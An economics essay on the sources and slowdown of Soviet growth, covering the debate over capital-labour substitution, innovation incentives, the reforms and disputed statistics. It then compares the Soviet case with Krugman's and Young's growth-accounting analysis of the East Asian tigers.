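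The two functions fit the data so similarly that a slightly better fit is weak evidence for either. In 1983 Weitzman wrote that "we do not know how to decide on statistical grounds alone" between them. Later estimates still disagreed. Bairam (1990), in *Capital-Labour Substitution and Slowdown in Soviet Economic Growth*, found that the elasticity for the whole economy was below 1 and falling quite rapidly. Bairam (1991), in *Elasticity of Substitution, Technical Progress and Returns to Scale*, found that Cobb-Douglas was the right function for four of the five branches of industry he tested. Easterly and Fischer re-estimated the elasticity for the whole economy in 1995, but their paper contained an error that surfaced only in 2008.

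### Bergson's reply

Abram Bergson, whose weights underlie the usual Soviet TFP figures, objected in 1979 that Weitzman's approach implied absurd returns to capital. The estimated annual return was between 38 and 199 percent in 1950 and 6 percent in 1969. At the top of that range, a new machine would have paid for itself in about six months. In Weitzman's later estimates, capital's share of industrial income fell from 80 percent in 1950 to 27 percent in 1978. Ofer thinks it reasonable that the return fell as machines accumulated, but not that far or that fast.

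With the Cobb-Douglas function, TFP growth in Soviet industry falls from 5 or 6 percent a year in the early 1950s to about 1 percent in the late 1970s. Weitzman found such a collapse hard to believe, partly because Soviet leaders had been paying far more attention to efficiency in the later years. That reason is not very persuasive, since leaders often start talking about efficiency when it is getting worse.

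By 1983 Bergson had tried a low elasticity himself. Ofer reprints his estimates of annual TFP growth for the material sectors, which are the whole economy except most services. Bergson assumed a return on capital of either 12 or 6 percent.

| | 12% return, elasticity 1 | 12% return, elasticity 0.5 | 6% return, elasticity 1 | 6% return, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
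| 1960–70 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 1970–75 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

At a 12 percent return, TFP growth falls by 3.3 percentage points when the elasticity is 1 and by only 0.9 when it is 0.5. At a 6 percent return, the falls are 3.6 and 1.3 points. The lower elasticity removes about two thirds to three quarters of the decline in TFP growth. Bad weather for farming in 1970–75 caused some of the rest.

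In his main calculation, which assumed an elasticity of 1 and a 12 percent return, Bergson tried to isolate technological progress by adjusting for education, shorter working hours, exhausted mines, poorer farmland, the weather and the move of workers out of farming, among other things. The remaining rate still fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1950s to 1.0 in the 1960s and 0.2 in 1970–75. These adjustments don't address Weitzman's objection to the constant weights in the calculation.

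### A low elasticity as a failure of innovation

The elasticity may depend on the quality of Soviet research, though both sides treated it as a separate fact about machines and workers. If engineers design a loom that needs half as many operators, the same workforce can run twice as many looms, and extra capital stays useful for longer. The economist Vladimir Kontorovich argued in 1985 that Soviet engineers had failed to do this, so new factories kept needing as many workers as before when there were none left to hire. Such an economy would produce figures much like Weitzman's, with each added machine contributing less than the last, but the underlying cause would be poor innovation.

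Weitzman's function also assumes that better technology, which raises A, makes capital and labour more productive in the same proportion. The economists Moses Abramovitz and Paul David criticised this assumption in 1973, in work on CES estimates in general. If new technology mainly makes additional machines more useful, capital's weight falls more slowly than the formula implies. TFP growth could then have declined even if the elasticity was low. Ofer doubts that much Soviet technical progress was of this kind, since growth was slowing so much.

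Popov attributes the low elasticity to the planners' preference for building new factories over re-equipping old ones. New factories needed more workers, whereas re-equipping old ones would have made their existing workers more productive. In the 1980s only about 30 percent of gross investment in Soviet industry replaced worn-out equipment, compared with 50 to 60 percent in American manufacturing. This preference did little harm while there was surplus labour, but it became more harmful once the villages had few people left to send to the factories.

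By 1983 Weitzman had come to accept part of this view. He agreed that poor investment policy and unsuccessful research shared the blame, and he thought only much heavier reliance on new technology could speed growth up again, whichever diagnosis was right.

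## The slowdown of 1970–1985 and the record of civilian innovation

Weitzman and his critics argued mostly about the years before 1970, but the steepest fall in growth came afterwards. The table gives Ofer's growth rates for 1928–85, in percent a year, excluding the 1940s, when the war kept growth very low.

| | Output (GNP) | Labour | Capital | Land | All inputs | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
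| 1928–40 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 6.8 | −0.1 | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

From 1950 onwards, the input totals use Bergson's weights. The 1928–40 row must use different weights, since Bergson's would give input growth of 5.1 percent for those years instead of 4.0 percent.

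Output growth fell by 3.2 percentage points between 1960–70 and 1980–85. Slower TFP growth accounts for 2.0 of those points, slower growth of labour for 0.6 and slower growth of capital for 0.6. In 1970–75 inputs grew as fast as in the 1960s, so the whole drop in output growth from 5.2 to 3.7 percent came from TFP. By 1980–85 output growth had fallen by another 1.7 points, and slower input growth accounts for 1.2 of those. This breakdown assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity was lower, as Weitzman thought, some of the apparent fall in TFP growth was really due to diminishing returns to capital.

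### The limit on investment

Capital grew faster than output in every period. By 1985 the Soviet Union had about 83 percent more capital for each rouble of output than in 1970, so it needed to invest a much larger share of its output to keep capital growing at the same pace. Ofer puts investment at 14 percent of output in 1950 and 33 percent in 1980, in constant 1970 prices. In current prices, the share stopped rising around 1960 and stayed at 27–29 percent. The two measures differ because investment goods became cheaper relative to other goods, so the same share of spending bought more of them. Few countries have invested such a large share of output for so long. Among the rich market economies in Ofer's comparison, only Japan and Norway did, and about 20 percent was normal.

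If the planners had insisted in 1980 on capital growth of 8 percent a year, as in the 1960s, while output grew by 2 percent, capital per rouble of output would have risen by nearly 6 percent a year. The investment share would have had to rise just as fast, from 33 percent in 1980 to about 66 percent in 1992. The output left for consumption, defence and everything else would have started to shrink in the first year.

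The planners let capital growth slow down, a policy change that Ofer dates to 1976. They had little room to shift more output from other uses into investment. Consumption had already fallen from 64 percent of output in 1950 to 55 percent in 1980, and defence took 15–17 percent by the early 1980s, about three times the American share. Cutting consumption further also weakened the incentive to work, because a bonus is worth little when there is little to buy in the shops.

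The labour supply was also close to its limit. In 1980 about 87 percent of Soviet people aged 15–64 were in work or looking for it, compared with 71 percent in the United States and 67 percent in the European members of the OECD. The workforce could therefore grow only as fast as the population, whose growth was slowing. Most new workers came from the Muslim populations, but most industry was in other republics.

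If capital can grow no faster than output, the growth accounting equation gives a simple result. Leaving out land, which had stopped growing:

output growth = (0.62 × labour growth + TFP growth) ÷ 0.67

If labour grew by 0.7 percent a year, as in 1980–85, and total factor productivity (TFP) did not grow, output would grow by about 0.65 percent a year. If TFP grew by 1.5 percent a year, as in the 1960s, output would grow by 2.9 percent. On these weights, the Soviet economy needed TFP growth to avoid near-stagnation, but its TFP was not growing.

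### Why factories avoided new technology

Most specialists still blamed weak innovation. Allen gives Bergson's 1978 book *Productivity and the Social System* as an example of this view, and he takes the standard argument for it, which concerns incentives, from the American economist Joseph Berliner, who published *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* in 1976. Ofer thinks the Soviet Union probably spent a larger share of output on research and development than the United States did, and employed more scientists and technicians, but it had trouble getting their work into factories. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country from 1964 to 1982, complained that managers avoided innovation "as the devil shies away from incense".

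Institutes separate from the factories did most of the research. They chose their own projects or took them from higher officials, and the factories that would use the results had little say. Many of the new methods were therefore of little practical use or reached the factory half-finished. Factory managers complained that the institutes' designs were too expensive or needed materials that nobody could supply. The institutes were rewarded for completing projects and papers, whether or not a factory used them.

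Moving the researchers into the factories would not have solved this, because managers earned their bonuses for meeting the year's output target. Suppose a plant has a target of 1,200 machines and loses a month to retooling. It makes 1,100, and the managers lose their bonuses, even if the new method would let them make 1,500 the next year. If they do make 1,500, the planners are likely to raise the target to match. A manager who controlled a research department therefore had reason to put its staff on current production. Glavneftemash, which made two thirds of the country's oilfield equipment, did this when demand for drilling rigs rose.

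Most of the gain from a better product went to the buyer. Suppose a factory makes a lathe for 1,000 roubles and sells it for 1,100. Its engineers design a new lathe that does the work of two old ones and costs 1,200 roubles to make. With the same 10 percent margin, the new one sells for 1,320 roubles. The buyer saves 880 roubles, since two old lathes would have cost 2,200. The factory earns only 20 roubles more per lathe, and its customers now need half as many.

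Managers could gain more by pretending to innovate than by innovating. Planners set most targets in roubles, because there were too many products to count separately. Harrison (2002) explains in *Economic Growth and Slowdown* that firms could introduce a supposedly new product, bargain for a higher price and meet the target with less effort.

In a market economy, a firm that never improves its products may lose customers to competitors that do. Soviet buyers usually had to accept whatever was available, and the state covered the losses of firms that fell behind. Berliner thought this lack of competition harmed innovation more than the lack of a market to allocate resources. He concluded that Soviet managers faced smaller risks from innovating than Western managers did, but also much smaller rewards.

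### Haste and borrowed technology

Ofer adds his own explanation, which he calls haste. Soviet leaders were in a hurry to catch up with the West and constantly pressed planners to raise the current year's output. He compares the effect to borrowing at a high rate of interest. Farms sowed land that should have lain fallow, which raised one harvest at the expense of later ones. Factories put off repairs. Planners built the main workshops of a new plant first and left roads, warehouses and housing for later, so the plant cost more to run for years. Research suffered in particular, because it needs spare time and materials, and very tight annual plans left neither. New plants often took so long to finish that their technology was out of date before they opened.

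This explanation has an advantage over Berliner's, because the effects of neglect build up over time. A country can put off repairs for twenty years and grow more slowly over the next ten as a result. But Ofer could describe these effects only in general terms, so we can't tell whether they were large enough to explain much of the slowdown.

Borrowing Western technology had also become harder. Antony Sutton, whom Ofer describes as probably the harshest Western judge of Soviet technology, reviewed hundreds of Soviet technologies from 1917 to 1965 and found that almost all of them came from abroad. Until the early 1960s Soviet engineers mostly bought single machines and copied them, which took little foreign currency but a lot of engineers' time. After that the government bought more equipment and whole factories from the West. But it still refused direct Western investment, restricted foreign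 experts' visits and the training of its own engineers abroad, and isolated its firms from foreign competition.

Western machinery made up only 6–7 percent of Soviet equipment investment at its peak in 1975–77, and technology imports then declined. The British specialist Philip Hanson estimated that these imports added at most half a percentage point a year to industrial growth, which Ofer converts to about a quarter of a point of GNP growth. Losing that entire contribution would explain only about an eighth of the 2.0-point fall in TFP growth. The end of easy copying may have mattered more, but nobody has estimated its effect.

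### The same institutions before and after 1970

Most of these obstacles were decades old by 1970. Easterly and Fischer point out that if research institutes and bonuses did not change around then, it is hard to see how they could have caused an abrupt drop in productivity. A constant obstacle would have slowed TFP growth in the 1950s as much as in the 1970s.

Defenders of the explanation can answer that the economy changed while the institutions stayed the same. In 1930 planners managed fairly few products, and the right choices were often obvious, such as building more steel mills. As products multiplied, the information planners needed grew much faster than output. According to Ofer, most specialists thought that this growing complexity had outweighed improvements in planning by the 1960s or 1970s. Growing complexity is a plausible reason for a gradual decline, but it does not explain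 a sudden drop well.

Allen also doubts that the incentives were as bad as Berliner believed, and he cites the cement industry as a counterexample. Alan Abouchar, who studied it in the 1970s, found that productivity rose, factories adopted better processes and planners matched production more closely to where people needed cement. Technical journals reported many experiments at the plants, where engineers improved heat-transfer equipment, redesigned chimneys to lose less heat, and fed kilns from both ends.

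Cement is a poor test of Berliner's argument, though, which applies mainly to new products and to changes that interrupt production. A tonne of cement is much the same from one year to the next, so an engineer who gets more out of a kiln helps the manager meet his target.

Comparing many industries gives better evidence. Saito and Nishimiya (1985), in *Structural Change in the Soviet Economy During the 1970s*, fitted a Cobb-Douglas function to eleven branches of the economy for 1950–79 and allowed TFP growth in each branch to jump at certain dates, which differ by a few years between branches. Adding up their estimates gives the following TFP growth rates for five of the branches, in percent a year.

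| | 1950s | 1960s | About 1968–75 | Late 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 5.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Chemicals | 3.6 | −1.2 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Construction materials | 9.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Iron and steel | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.9 |
| Machinery | 6.1 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

TFP growth fell in nearly every branch around 1960, recovered in power and chemicals around 1968, and fell again in most branches around 1975. Managers worked under much the same incentives throughout, so these changes are hard to explain by incentives alone. Construction materials, the branch that includes cement, did well until the mid-1970s and then slumped with the rest. Machinery kept up its pace, but Soviet statistics overstated output most in this branch, so some of its progress may be hidden inflation.

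Saito and Nishimiya thought the slump after 1975 was exceptional and probably temporary, but Ofer's figures for 1980–85 show no recovery. According to the preface to Saito and Nishimiya's paper, a residual should be called "technical progress" only with caution, since a shortage of workers or raw materials would lower it too.

In Harrison's annual figures, the break comes at about the same time. Soviet output per head grew by 3.3 percent a year in 1964–69, 3.8 percent in 1969–73 and 0.9 percent in 1973–82. Ofer's table shows growth in total output dropping to 3.7 percent in 1970–75, partly because the period starts in an unusually good year and ends in a bad one. Growth also slowed in the rest of the world after 1973. Soviet output per head was 36 percent of the American level in both 1973 and 1982, but fell from 49 to 45 percent of the western European level. Harrison attributes the milder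 slowdown before 1973 to the end of recovery from the war, and thinks the later one must have had new causes.

### Researchers and equipment moved to the military

Allen suggests that one new cause was the arms race. He relies on the specialists Robert Campbell and Vladimir Kontorovich, who found that the Soviet government had moved research staff and equipment from civilian to military work. According to Campbell, in the decade before 1985 the defence ministries took most of the additional resources for research, especially technical staff, and left civilian research short. They also won the competition for investment, so the factories that made civilian machinery could not modernise. Kontorovich counted the new machines and other products that Soviet industry brought into use each year. The number fell from the 1960s to 1985, and the fall was largely confined to civilian products.

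Individual factories had the same trouble. The Nevskii works built good 10-megawatt compressors for gas pipelines by the mid-1970s but never managed to make a reliable 25-megawatt model. The most successful large Soviet compressor used a converted jet engine from the Ministry of the Aviation Industry. Gas was a top civilian priority, but it still lost out to the military for skilled people and good equipment.

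Military research also shows that the Soviet system could innovate when leaders cared enough. Defence projects had the best staff, reliable supplies, better rewards and some freedom from ordinary planning. But this left less for everyone else, and secrecy kept almost all the results out of civilian factories.

The arms race also took money from investment, but this was a smaller problem. The CIA concluded that defence spending rose from 12 percent of output in 1966–70 to 16 percent in 1981–85. Allen calculates that if all the increase had gone into investment instead, the investment share would have risen from 36 to 40 percent. With capital wearing out at 3 percent a year, this would have raised capital growth by about 1 percentage point and output growth by about 0.3. In projections for 1980–2000 from Sovmod, a large statistical model of the Soviet economy, cutting the growth of defence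 spending from 4.5 percent a year to zero also had a small effect, raising output growth by only 0.12 percentage points.

Allen's larger claim concerns TFP. Its growth fell by 2 points between the 1960s and 1980–85. If the arms race caused the whole fall, then without it output would have grown by 4 percent a year in 1980–85 instead of 2. That would account for 62 percent of the slowdown from the 5.2 percent of the 1960s. (Allen's text uses 5.7 percent for the 1960s, which lowers the share to 54 percent.)

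This estimate is an upper limit, because it attributes all of the lost TFP growth to military research. Allen himself attributes much of the same loss to wasted investment in industries such as steel and oil. Bad harvests in the early 1970s also lowered TFP. His argument needs an estimate of how much civilian research had been adding to TFP before the researchers left, and he doesn't give one.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the innovation record. If Soviet institutes rarely produced anything that factories could use, and most new technology came from abroad, taking researchers away from civilian work should have done little harm. Allen can avoid this problem because he rates civilian innovation more highly than Berliner does. Anyone who accepts Berliner's account has to argue that the lost researchers mattered mainly for adapting foreign machines. The timing is also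 uncertain. According to Ofer, the government halved the growth of real defence spending in the mid-1970s, from about 4 to 2 percent a year, and almost froze weapons purchases. Campbell's figures concern researchers and factory equipment, so both may be right, but the pressure on civilian industry did not simply rise with the military budget.

### The attempts at intensive growth

Soviet leaders had recognised the limits of extensive growth well before 1970. When Brezhnev and his prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, took over in 1964, the official growth figures were falling and the supply of spare rural workers was running out. According to Harrison, the leadership wanted existing factories to produce more with the same resources, education to improve workers' skills, and unskilled industrial workers to move to more productive jobs.

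Kosygin announced the main reform in September 1965. Planners would judge firms by sales as well as output, so that a factory would gain nothing from making goods nobody wanted. They would fix targets for longer periods, so that a firm that did well would not immediately face a higher target. Firms would pay bonuses out of their profits and buy many of their materials from each other under contract. The state would still own the firms and set the main targets.

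The reform depended on prices, because profits encourage efficiency only if prices reflect costs. In 1966–67 the government revised its wholesale prices, but officials had to set tens of thousands of them, and they based them on average costs that soon went out of date. Some managers used their new freedom to stop making goods that other factories needed, because the official prices were too low to earn a profit. Planners stepped in to order the missing goods, which overrode the new contracts and left profits a poor measure of how well a firm was run. By the early 1970s the government had quietly dropped most of the reform.

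Under an experiment that began in 1967, the Shchekino chemical works could cut its workforce and share the saved wages among the remaining workers, as long as it met its output target. Within three years it had about 15 percent fewer workers, and output per worker had more than doubled. By the early 1980s the authorities said that 11,000 enterprises with 21 million employees were using the system. But once Shchekino had given up its spare workers, the planners had no reason to honor the original terms. They kept changing the rules and took back part of the savings. Bonuses disappeared, people left, and by the early 1980s the plant was failing. Elsewhere, managers joined the scheme on paper and kept spare workers in another part of the firm.

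In 1973 the government began to combine research institutes and factories under one management, which addressed the separation that Berliner had criticised. Ofer calls the results mixed at best, since annual output targets still came first. The government tried again to improve planning with a major decree in July 1979. Gertrude Schroeder, an American specialist on the Soviet economy, called the sequence of reforms a treadmill. During the eleventh Five Year Plan (1981–85), inputs grew by 2.5 percent a year and output by only 2.0 percent. Growth was still entirely extensive, fifteen years after the leadership had set out to change it.

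Ofer compares partial reform to moving traffic to the other side of the road a few cars at a time. A manager who earned a bonus for profits but had to obey orders about output could not serve both aims. Haste made this worse, because any reform disrupts production at first, and leaders with annual targets would not accept the lost output.

Harrison thinks the leaders also misjudged the growth rate they were trying to restore. He draws on the Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy, who argued that the rapid growth of the 1950s was largely recovery from the war. On this view, growth would have slowed whatever the government did, and the plans were too ambitious from the start.

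Abandoning the 1965 reform probably didn't cause the slowdown either. Harrison finds no strong evidence that the reform raised growth in the late 1960s or that abandoning it lowered growth later. A stronger test would require an economy that carried the reform through, which the Soviet Union never did.

### Hidden inflation and the disputed growth rates

All of this relies on statistics that people had strong reasons to distort. Factories reported the figures their bonuses depended on, and some raised prices by passing off unimproved products as new, which added hidden inflation to the official growth rates. Ofer and most other Western scholars thought the government did not keep a second, secret set of accounts, because planners needed the published figures too.

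In the late 1980s the Russian economist Grigorii Khanin, one of the first domestic critics of the official statistics to get a public hearing, published his own estimates of Soviet growth. Harrison compares his growth rates, in percent a year, with the official ones and the CIA's. Khanin and the official statisticians measured material output, which leaves out most services, while the CIA measured GNP.

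| | Official | Khanin | CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| 1960–65 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 1965–70 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 1970–75 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 1975–80 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 1980–85 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 1985–87 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 1950–87 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

(The official average of 6.6 comes from compounding the rows above it. Harrison prints 5.8 in his table and 5.2 in his text, and neither matches them.)

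Khanin was far more critical of Soviet statistics than the CIA, yet both arrived at 3.8 percent a year for 1950–87. The agreement is partly luck, because Khanin's growth estimates are much higher than the CIA's for the 1950s and much lower after 1975, and the differences cancel out over the whole period. If he was right, the slowdown was worse than Ofer's table implies. With Ofer's input growth of 2.5 percent, Khanin's 0.6 percent for 1980–85 would mean that TFP fell by 1.9 percent a year, though this is a rough calculation because his measure of output is narrower.

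The CIA also revised its estimates. Its later figures, given in 1982 prices in Harrison's table, show growth of 3.0 percent in 1970–75 and 1.9 percent in 1975–80, compared with 3.7 and 2.6 percent in Ofer's table. On the later figures, almost all of the slowdown had happened by 1980.

A few Western specialists thought the CIA's growth rates were too low. William Lee and Steven Rosefielde argued that the higher prices of new products reflected real improvements in quality, and Lee estimated growth of 7.7 percent a year for 1955–75. Most of their colleagues rejected this. Estimates of the size of the economy differed far more than estimates of its growth. Harrison collects estimates for the 1980s that put Soviet income per head anywhere from 12 to 57 percent of the American level. Nobody disputed that growth had slowed, since it fell by more than half between the 1950s and the early 1980s in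 all three series.

Hidden inflation in the figures for capital could also have made TFP growth look worse than it was. Some British specialists wondered whether real investment was still growing by the early 1980s. Ofer reports estimates of 1 to 3 percent a year for hidden inflation in investment, mainly in the late 1970s. The effect on the capital stock was much smaller, because most of the stock was old and a census in the early 1970s had corrected earlier errors. Even if the full 3 points had carried over to the capital stock, TFP growth in 1980–85 would rise only from −0.5 to about 0.5 percent a year, assuming a capital weight of 0.33. That would account for only half of the fall since the 1960s. To remove the fall completely, capital would have had to grow by about 0.2 percent a year instead of 6.3.

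## Krugman in 1994 and the test in East Asia

Three years after the Soviet Union broke up, the American economist Paul Krugman revived the debate about its growth to make a point about East Asia, whose economies many people expected to overtake the West. Krugman thought they were repeating the mistake of around 1960, when observers projected Soviet growth rates forward without asking where the growth came from. His argument runs as follows:

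1. Soviet output grew quickly because employment, schooling and above all capital grew quickly, while efficiency hardly improved.
2. No country can keep raising these inputs at such a pace, and extra capital brings diminishing returns.
3. So Soviet growth was almost certain to slow down.
4. Singapore also grew by adding inputs, with no gain in efficiency.
5. So Singapore would slow down too.

Krugman illustrates diminishing returns with a hypothetical country whose workforce is constant. Each worker has $10,000 of equipment and produces $10,000 a year, and new equipment earns a 40 percent return. If the country invests 20 percent of its output, it adds $2,000 of equipment per worker in the first year, which raises output per worker by $800, or 8 percent. By the time each worker has $20,000 of equipment, output per worker is at most $14,000 and the return has fallen to perhaps 25 or 30 percent.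 Investing 20 percent of output then raises output per worker by $700 to $840, so growth is 5 or 6 percent (5.3 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 1). Doubling the investment share would bring growth back above 10 percent, but a country can't double it again from 40 percent.

This describes only part of the Soviet slowdown, since on Ofer's figures most of the fall in growth after the 1960s came from lower TFP growth. An elasticity of substitution well below 1 could explain much of that, but Krugman doesn't discuss the elasticity.

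Krugman's case is stronger for Singapore. Its economy grew by 8.5 percent a year from 1966 to 1990, three times as fast as the US economy, and income per head grew by 6.6 percent a year. The employed share of the population rose from 27 to 51 percent. In 1966 more than half the workers had no formal education, and by 1990 two thirds had finished secondary school. Investment rose from 11 percent of output to more than 40 percent. None of these changes can be repeated. The rise in employment added about 2.6 percentage points a year to growth in income per head, so output per worker grew by only 4.0 percent a year.

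### Alwyn Young's growth accounting

Krugman took the Singapore figures from Alwyn Young, an MIT economist who had studied the four "tigers": Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. *The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young 1994) sorts workers by sex, age and schooling and gives more weight to the better-paid groups. A better-educated workforce therefore counts as more labour, not as higher TFP. Young also let the weights of capital and labour change over time with their shares of income. The table gives his growth rates in percent a year. The figures for South Korea and Taiwan leave out farming.

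| | Output | Capital | Labour | Labour's weight | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1966–91 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 0.63 | 2.3 |
| Singapore, 1966–90 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 0.47 | −0.3 |
| South Korea, 1966–90 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 6.4 | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan, 1966–90 | 9.1 | 12.3 | 5.1 | 0.71 | 1.9 |

Capital's weight in Singapore is 0.53, so growth in capital and labour contributes 0.53 × 11.5 + 0.47 × 5.7 = 8.8 percentage points a year, slightly more than output grew. Krugman called this growth "an economic twin of the growth of Stalin's Soviet Union".

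The description fits the other three tigers less well. Young stressed that their TFP growth was ordinary for the time, comparing it with 1.4 percent a year in the United States in 1947–73, 2.0 in Brazil in 1950–80 and 4.1 in Japan in 1952–73. But TFP growth rose between the 1970s and the 1980s in South Korea, from about 1 percent a year to 2.5, and in Taiwan, from 1.5 to 2.5. Soviet TFP growth fell from 1.5 percent in the 1960s to −0.5 in the early 1980s.

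The figure for Singapore is also the shakiest. Its statisticians did not adjust 40 percent or more of manufacturing output for price changes, and Young had to estimate construction in the 1950s partly from cement imports. *Is Anything Left of the Debate about the Sources of Growth* (Felipe and McCombie, 2023), a survey of the debate, reports that Young's published version of 1995 puts TFP growth at 0.2 percent instead of −0.3. It also quotes doubts that Krugman raised in 1992 but left out of his 1994 article. Singapore imported goods worth more than its output, largely parts for its factories to assemble. Its output was therefore a small difference between two large totals, and Krugman thought it might have grown faster than the statistics showed.

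Krugman also relied on Jong-Il Kim and Lawrence Lau, who had estimated a production function from data on the four tigers and five rich countries. They could not reject the hypothesis that the tigers had made no technical progress. This is weaker than evidence of no progress, because an imprecise method could fail to reject that hypothesis even if the tigers had made progress.

### The replies

The World Bank had concluded in 1993 that about a third of growth in eight successful Asian economies came from productivity. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Not-So-Miraculous 'Asian Miracle'* describes how Frank Gibney, president of the Pacific Basin Institute, used this figure against Krugman. The figure does little to weaken Krugman's argument, because one of the eight economies was Japan, which he had already treated as an exception, and a third is close to productivity's share of Soviet growth in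 the 1950s and 1960s (28–29 percent on Ofer's figures). Krugman replied that even the World Bank's study did not support the idea that the tigers were rapidly catching up with Western efficiency.

Chang-Tai Hsieh made a more serious challenge by measuring TFP from incomes instead of quantities. An economy that becomes no more efficient cannot pay both higher wages and a higher return on capital. TFP growth therefore equals wage growth times labour's weight plus growth in the return on capital times capital's weight. Young's figures imply that wages in Singapore grew by 8.5 − 5.7 = 2.8 percent a year, while the return on capital changed by 8.5 − 11.5 = −3.0 percent a year. The weighted sum is again −0.3. But a fall of 3 percent a year would have halved the return on capital by 1990, and Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, found that it had stayed constant.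 With the same wage growth and a constant return, TFP growth would be 0.47 × 2.8 = 1.3 percent a year. Hsieh's own estimates exceed the usual ones by more than 2 percentage points for Singapore and 1 percentage point for Taiwan, and are similar for South Korea and Hong Kong.

Fernald and Neiman (2011) explain the gap by noting that the Singaporean government favoured some firms, many of them foreign, with cheap loans and tax breaks. These firms could profitably use capital that earned less than the market return. Hsieh's measure leaves them out, so it shows a steady return while the average was falling. Shrinking monopoly profits also lowered the return that Young's figures imply. After allowing for both, Fernald and Neiman conclude that technology in Singapore got slightly worse, much as Young had found. Output in the favoured firms grew by nearly 10 percent a year for two decades while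 their technology declined. The other firms grew by about 6 percent a year, and their technology improved. The Soviet Union also gave cheap capital to favoured enterprises, and the practice seems to have had a similar effect on efficiency in Singapore.

Richard Nelson and Howard Pack objected in 1999 to Young's weights. Capital per worker rose enormously in East Asia, yet capital's share of income hardly changed. This could mean that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was 1, or that it was lower and labour-saving technology kept capital's share from falling. In the second case, Young's weight for capital includes some of the effect of new technology, and his estimate of TFP growth is too low. If the right weight for South Korea was 0.20 instead of 0.32, for example, TFP growth would be 2.5 percent a year. The objection is as hard to test as Weitzman's estimate was,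 because the inputs again grew smoothly.

Yasuba (2001), in *Beyond Krugman's Myth of Asia's Miracle*, accepts that inputs grew quickly but denies that this took much sacrifice, because falling birth rates had raised the working-age share of the population. This answers Krugman's claim that the tigers' growth was a reward for giving up present consumption. It doesn't rebut his forecast of slower growth, because the working-age share can't keep rising and eventually falls as people retire.

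### What happened after 1994

Critics often remember Krugman's 1994 forecast as bolder than it was. He expected East Asia to keep growing faster than the West for at least another decade, though more slowly than before. He thought that by 2010 the projections of Asian supremacy might look almost as silly as the old forecasts of Soviet supremacy. Felipe and McCombie summarise him as predicting Soviet-style stagnation, which is a stronger claim than any he made about the tigers.

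In 1997 a financial crisis hit much of East Asia and seemed to prove Krugman right. The trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati called this vindication an illusion in *Notes on Krugman's Article on Myth of Asian Miracle* (1998) and maintained that the miracle had been real. Krugman agreed that his argument had nothing to do with the causes of the crisis.

Growth in the tigers eventually slowed, but only after they had become rich. By the mid-1990s all four had reached high-income status or were about to. Yasuba reports that Singapore overtook the United States in income per head in 1997. South Korea had started much poorer than Singapore, but Sarel (1995), in *Growth in East Asia*, calculates that the average Korean in 1990 was 638 percent richer than his parents had been in 1960, compared with 72 percent for the average person outside Asia. Russian output fell almost every year from 1989 until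 1999. Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan all have higher incomes per head than Russia today.

Young's own numbers pointed to this outcome for three of the tigers. Once investment stops rising as a share of output, output per unit of labour grows at about the rate of TFP growth divided by labour's weight. With Young's figures, that is 3.7 percent a year for Hong Kong, 2.7 for Taiwan and 2.4 for South Korea, which are healthy rates for a rich country. The same calculation for the Soviet Union in 1980–85 gives about −0.8 percent.

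For Singapore it gives −0.6 percent, or 0.4 percent with the 1995 estimate. At those rates, Singapore should have nearly stagnated soon after its investment share peaked in 1984, yet it kept growing fast for at least another decade. TFP growth may have picked up, or Young may have underestimated it. Schooling may also have sustained growth for longer than Krugman expected. In Young's figures, better education and an older, more experienced workforce added about 3 percentage points a year to labour growth in the 1980s.

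Krugman thought Japan might never catch up with the United States in income per head, and after adjusting for prices it still hasn't. In 1973 Japanese income per head was 55 percent of the American level, and at the growth rates of 1963–73 it would have overtaken the United States by 1985. By 1992 it had reached only 83 percent. But Japan had very fast TFP growth in its boom years, so its slowdown can't be explained as the end of growth based on inputs alone. Growth also slows when a country has already adopted most of the technology it can borrow.

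### Why similar mobilization ended differently

The share of growth that comes from inputs is a poor guide to whether a country will get rich. Inputs account for 85 percent of South Korea's growth in Young's figures, compared with 71 percent for the Soviet Union in the 1960s. The Korean share is higher partly because Young counts schooling as labour. Without that, it would be about 78 percent, still higher than the Soviet share.

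Krugman mentions a better guide, the level of efficiency. He wrote that Singapore's economy had "always been relatively efficient" and had simply lacked capital and educated workers. Suppose two countries invest the same share of output and have the same workforce, but one gets half as much output from the same inputs. With an elasticity of 1 and a capital weight of 0.33, the inefficient country ends up with about 36 percent of the other's income. Its income falls below half because lower output also means less investment, and so less capital. Both countries grow by adding capital and eventually slow down, but the efficient one does so at nearly three times the income of the other.

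Economists disagree about what made the tigers efficient. Park and Lau (2015) divide them into those who credit accumulation and those who credit assimilation, the skill of taking in foreign technology, helped by government support and export promotion. Nelson and Pack, in the second group, argue that any country can buy machines, and that the tigers stood out for the effort they put into learning to use them well. The Soviet Union also bought Western machines, but it kept out foreign investors and competitors.

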